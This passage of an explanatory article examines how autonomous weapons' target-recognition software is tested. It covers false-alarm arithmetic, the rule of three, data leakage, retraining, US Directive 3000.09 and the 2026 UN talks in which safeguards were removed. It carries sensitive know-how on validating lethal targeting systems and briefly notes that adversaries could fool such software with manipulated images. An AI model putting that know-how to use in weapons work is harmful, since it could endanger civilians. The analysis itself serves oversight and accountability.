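Albergotti compares autonomous weapons with self-driving cars, which can cause horrific accidents and still kill fewer people than human drivers. The comparison leaves out the number of attacks, as Albergotti partly acknowledges. A self-driving car makes a journey somebody would have made anyway, but targeting software can also make additional strikes possible. If the error rate fell from 4 to 2 percent while the number of strikes rose from 100 to 300, the number of strikes on wrong targets would rise from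 four to six.

The argument also does not cover mistakes that people and software share. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up these errors if it copies current practice. A human reviewer may not catch them. In a report carried by MyJoyOnline, Representative Sara Jacobs, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, said that AI tools fail in subtle ways "and yet operators continue to over-trust them".

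A fair test would give the same recordings to rested operators, to tired operators working under time pressure, to software alone and to operators using the software. The recordings would need to include decoys, civilians, surrendering soldiers and buildings whose use had changed. The correct answers would need to come from evidence that neither the operators nor the software had seen, such as ground inspections, hospital records or interviews. The researchers would also need to count the real targets each group missed, because a reviewer could avoid harming civilians by rejecting every target.

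Armies could add operational records of how many strikes they made with and without AI, what each one hit, and how often a person overruled the software. These records would need to include strikes that drew no complaints, because an error rate can't be calculated from the known errors alone. Lewis considers assessing strikes more important than whether a person or a machine makes the decision, since an army that doesn't do so can't know whether its tools are helping.

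The American military has a procedure for part of this, a three-stage damage assessment. In the third stage, analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said this stage almost always immediately follows a noteworthy strike, but in early July, four months after Minab, commanders still hadn't ordered it. An American official said the separate investigation was meant to replace it.

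## Is there enough data to show that such a weapon is reliable?

A developer may have enough labelled images to train a recogniser but not enough to show how rarely it makes serious mistakes. Near-duplicates, simulated scenes and labels with a few errors can be useful in training, but a test needs correct labels and images that are independent of the training set. If serious mistakes are supposed to be rare, the test also needs thousands of cases.

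### Why test data have to be separate

A model can fit its training images perfectly and still fail on others, so developers usually divide their labelled images into three sets. They train on the first, use the second (the validation set) to choose between versions of the model, and save the third for a final test. The Avengers team keeps a validation set.

The third set is necessary because choosing the version with the highest score partly selects for luck. Suppose a developer compares 20 versions on 100 images, and each version would be right 80 percent of the time in the long run. If their errors are unrelated, the highest score will be about 87 percent by chance, and the version that earned it will score around 80 percent on new images. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same images, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows as the developer compares more versions.

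Test results also depend on how the developer divides the images between training and testing. If every tenth frame of each flight goes into the test set, nearly every test frame has a training frame recorded a fraction of a second before or after it. The model can then score well by recognising that particular tank in that particular field. Dividing the data by flight prevents this. Dividing it by place, season and individual vehicle is stricter, and comes closer to measuring how the weapon will perform on vehicles and ground its developers never filmed, which is what a commander needs to know. The MSTAR radar set doesn't meet this standard, which helps explain how a network could identify most of its vehicles using the ground around them.

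A simulated test has a different weakness if its images come from the same flawed 3D model as the training images, such as the French team's BTR-60 with its misplaced spoilers. Both sets then contain the same false radar echo, and a network that recognises the vehicle by this echo will pass the test. More simulated test images make the score more precise but no closer to the network's accuracy on real vehicles. A second simulator helps only where its errors differ from the first one's, and the two may well share a 3D model.

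Simulation is still a good way to look for failures. If a recogniser mistakes a simulated bus for a missile launcher at dusk, the developer can repeat the case with a real bus. But to estimate a failure rate from simulation, the developer would have to run the same cases in both settings and show that the simulated results predict the real ones, which again takes real test data.

### Rare targets and false alarms

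Suppose a drone's software examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. With a recall of 70 percent, it marks 70 of the targets. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it also marks 99 of the other 9,900 objects. Its precision is 70/169, or 41 percent, so most of the objects it marks are not targets. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1 percent, it marks about ten objects by mistake, and precision rises to about 88 percent.

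In general,

precision = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of objects that are real targets. When p is small, precision depends mostly on f, which military announcements tend to leave out. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says its detector in DELTA finds 70 percent of enemy targets, but gives no false-alarm rate, so the precision could be 41 percent, 88 percent or some other figure.

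The 70 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing how the ministry counted the targets that its software missed. Suppose there are 100 tanks in an area and analysts find 80 of them in the video. If the software marks 56 of those 80 and none of the other 20, its recall appears to be 70 percent but is actually 56 percent. A proper count needs another source for where the tanks were, such as a ground survey.

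Testers seldom film 10,000 objects to get 100 targets. They can instead stage a test with a much higher share of targets than a battlefield would have, then use the formula to calculate precision at a realistic p. But 100 targets is still a small sample, so a recogniser that finds 70 of them could have a long-run recall between about 60 and 78 percent.

### How many trials are enough?

If a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, testers usually set this chance to 5 percent:

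(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a weapon completes n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate p is about 3/n when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than this limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5 percent. To show that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

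The rule also gives the number of non-targets a recogniser must correctly reject before a developer can claim a given false-alarm rate. The precision figures below assume 70 percent recall and one target per 100 objects, as before.

| False-alarm rate to be shown | Resulting precision | Non-targets needed, with no false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 60 |
| 1% | 41% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 88% | 3,000 |
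| 0.01% | 99% | 30,000 |

A recogniser's true false-alarm rate has to be well below the limit of 1 in 1,000 for it to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is 1 in 3,000, the recogniser has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 3,000 non-targets without an error. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74 percent. The test can continue after an error, but showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 then takes about 4,700 trials with one error and about 6,300 with two.

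Reliability also depends on whether a trial means one object or one flight. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 per object, a drone that examines 500 non-targets on one flight has a 39 percent chance of marking at least one of them as a target. If it attacks the first object it marks, its only attack could be on a non-target. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 1 in 1,000 per flight, the rate per object would have to be about 2 in a million. Showing this would require testing the system on 1.5 million independent non-targets without a false alarm.

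Video frames are far from independent. A rough correction for n frames with m frames per flight is

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how alike the results within a flight are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 3,000 frames come from 30 flights, with 100 frames each and a ρ of 0.9, they provide about as much evidence as 33 independent trials. Even if the model makes no errors on them, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 9 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for 3,000 independent trials.

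By this standard, the published tests of military recognisers are small. TNO's final test used 449 photographs of 15 vehicle types, or about 30 per type. A detector that found the vehicle in all 30 photographs of one type could still miss up to 10 percent of such vehicles in the long run. The test was large enough to compare training methods, which was TNO's purpose. The usual MSTAR test has 3,203 images, but they show the same few vehicles from different directions.

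Ukraine has far more data. Its labelled frames came from tens of thousands of flights, so if the ministry kept a tenth of these for testing, it would have between 2,000 and 10,000 test flights. That could be enough to show that the software fails on no more than about 1 in 1,000 flights overall. But an average over all flights can hide a much higher failure rate in snow or at dusk. Four seasons, three times of day and three states of cover make 36 sets of conditions, each with roughly 55 to 280 test flights. Even if the software never failed, the upper limit on its failure rate in each set would be between 1 and 5 percent. Showing a limit of 1 in 1,000 for every set would take 108,000 flights without a failure.

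Recorded flights also test only the recogniser. An autonomous drone steers towards what it has marked, which changes the images its camera captures next. Testers therefore have to fly the complete weapon as well. At 20 flights a day, 3,000 flights in one set of conditions take 150 days.

Testers can learn more from each trial by recording how close every non-target came to the threshold, not only whether it crossed it. If most tractors score 0.1 and a few score 0.6 against a threshold of 0.8, testers can roughly estimate how often one will reach 0.8. This estimate assumes that the highest scores follow the same pattern as the rest, which would not hold for a new kind of decoy. Testers can also combine results from conditions that they have good reason to think are equivalent.

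Governments should decide how low to set the limit. Showing that a weapon meets a limit of 1 in 100 would take only 300 error-free trials for each set of conditions. An army might accept that limit for a drone hunting tanks in an area that civilians have left, but probably not for one flying over a town.

### Retraining weakens the old results

A test result applies to one version of the software. Retraining can change all of a model's weights, which can change how it classifies even objects that the new data didn't include. A newer version might correct 60 errors on the old test images and introduce 40 new ones. Its score would improve by 20 images, but if the 40 new errors were buses and ambulances mistaken for targets, the weapon would be more dangerous.

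The obvious first check is to run the new version on the old recordings, which takes minutes. This can't fully replace a new test, because the old recordings don't show whatever change at the front made retraining necessary. The test set also becomes less independent each time developers look at its results and adjust the model. For example, if they reverse a change because the score fell, they have used the test images to choose a model, as they would a validation set.

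A weapon updated weekly would need 156,000 new failure-free trials a year to show that each version has a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in a single set of conditions. No army is likely to do that. The realistic alternatives are to update less often, accept weaker evidence, or limit what an update may change. For example, a developer could keep a separate, well-tested filter that blocks attacks on anything resembling a bus, and retrain only the tank detector. The army would still have to retest the filter when buses or cameras changed.

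### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the military buys them. Each weapon must undergo rigorous hardware and software checks, then realistic tests during development and under operational conditions. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures.

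For weapons that use AI, the directive also requires testers to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. After the first operational tests, any further change needs "appropriate" testing to ensure that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more tests. The directive thus requires that a weapon can be retrained quickly and that it be tested again after changes, but it doesn't explain how to do both when updates come every week.

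The directive sets no maximum failure rate and no number of trials. It requires the military to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and specifies that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. A Pentagon under secretary is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Without a maximum failure rate for each weapon, nobody can tell whether a test was large enough. A single rate for all weapons would make little sense, because a mistaken shot at an incoming missile and a mistaken strike on a house have very different consequences.

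Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. For the second approval, the officials must verify that tests assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, and that developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved. Routine retraining on new pictures of the same tanks probably doesn't require a new review, but the change must still be tested.

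The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The weapon must still be tested, but no senior official then has to confirm that the tests were adequate. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers to Congress, including the reasons for them and their expected duration.

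### A revision was due in September

The June 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. The Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS.

The White House memorandum calls for rapid deployment without "unnecessary barriers", but also for rigorous testing and AI that is reliable and robust. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not intended for. The rule of three measures only reliability, so three thousand trials without a failure in summer fields would not show how well the weapon works in snow.

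The memorandum also gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI to the White House for review. The methods will be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them. The memorandum called for shared exchanges of data and models between agencies, and for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The exchanges and test range could be more useful than a new definition, because several programmes could then use the same expensive test recordings.

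Gallego (2026), a US senator from Arizona, questioned in a letter to the Pentagon whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops. The senator also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and warned that an adversary might trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Ordinary reliability tests would miss that danger. The rule of three assumes a steady failure rate, but an adversary who finds one picture that fools the software can use it on every flight.

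The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the existing review process into law. Its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act, completed on 10 June, would also set criteria for testing, require weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses happen more often than serious failures, so testers can learn from them sooner. But the draft gives much of the testing oversight to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

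CSIS proposes extending the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs other weapons to attack them. If the Pentagon agreed, it would have to test such software as well as the munitions the software commands. CSIS also argues that American forces should start experimenting with autonomy in training exercises now, because Russia learns from every mission. Exercises would be good trials because the organisers know where every vehicle is and can count the ones the software missed. They would provide less evidence of how the weapon copes with a real enemy's vehicles and decoys.

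### The United Nations talks

The same question came up in Geneva, where states have spent three years discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. The talks produce only non-binding recommendations, but these could form the basis of a treaty.

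In early September 2026, diplomats met to finish a draft. The American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours on the final day having safeguards removed, according to Washington Post reporting summarised by IANS and the Ukrainian news site NV. The Post relied on documents and on three people familiar with the closed session. The deleted text included requirements that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack, as well as a clause on ethical considerations.

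Human Rights Watch listed other cuts from the text, including references to explainability and traceability, which would have helped investigators work out how a weapon chose its target. The final text still says that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that can't operate within the laws of war.

Neither government explains the deletions in these accounts. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) reports that the US State Department and the Russian foreign ministry didn't respond to the Post. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said the American team had come ready to defend US military autonomy, but that is a critic's view of the team's motives.

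It is easier to understand why the requirement for human review was deleted. Requiring a person to review every target identified by AI would leave little room for autonomous weapons, and both countries want to keep that option.

The United States' objection to "reliable" is odder, because the directive lists reliability and traceability among the Pentagon's own principles for AI, and the White House memorandum also demands reliable AI. Washington may accept the standard but not want other countries to judge whether its weapons meet it. "Predictable" is also harder to satisfy than "reliable". A recogniser might fail only once in 1,000 trials, but nobody could predict which one, so a strict reading of "predictable" could rule out machine learning altogether.

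The remaining restrictions still depend on test data, because a government can't know whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians without measuring how often it gets this wrong. But the deletions removed the explicit requirement that a weapon be reliable, so other states have less to cite when they ask for the test results.

The talks work by consensus, so either country can block a stronger text. Nicole van Rooijen, head of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, told the Post that the two could hold up progress that the vast majority of states want. In late September, IANS reported that states would meet again in November to decide whether to move towards formal negotiations on a new international agreement.
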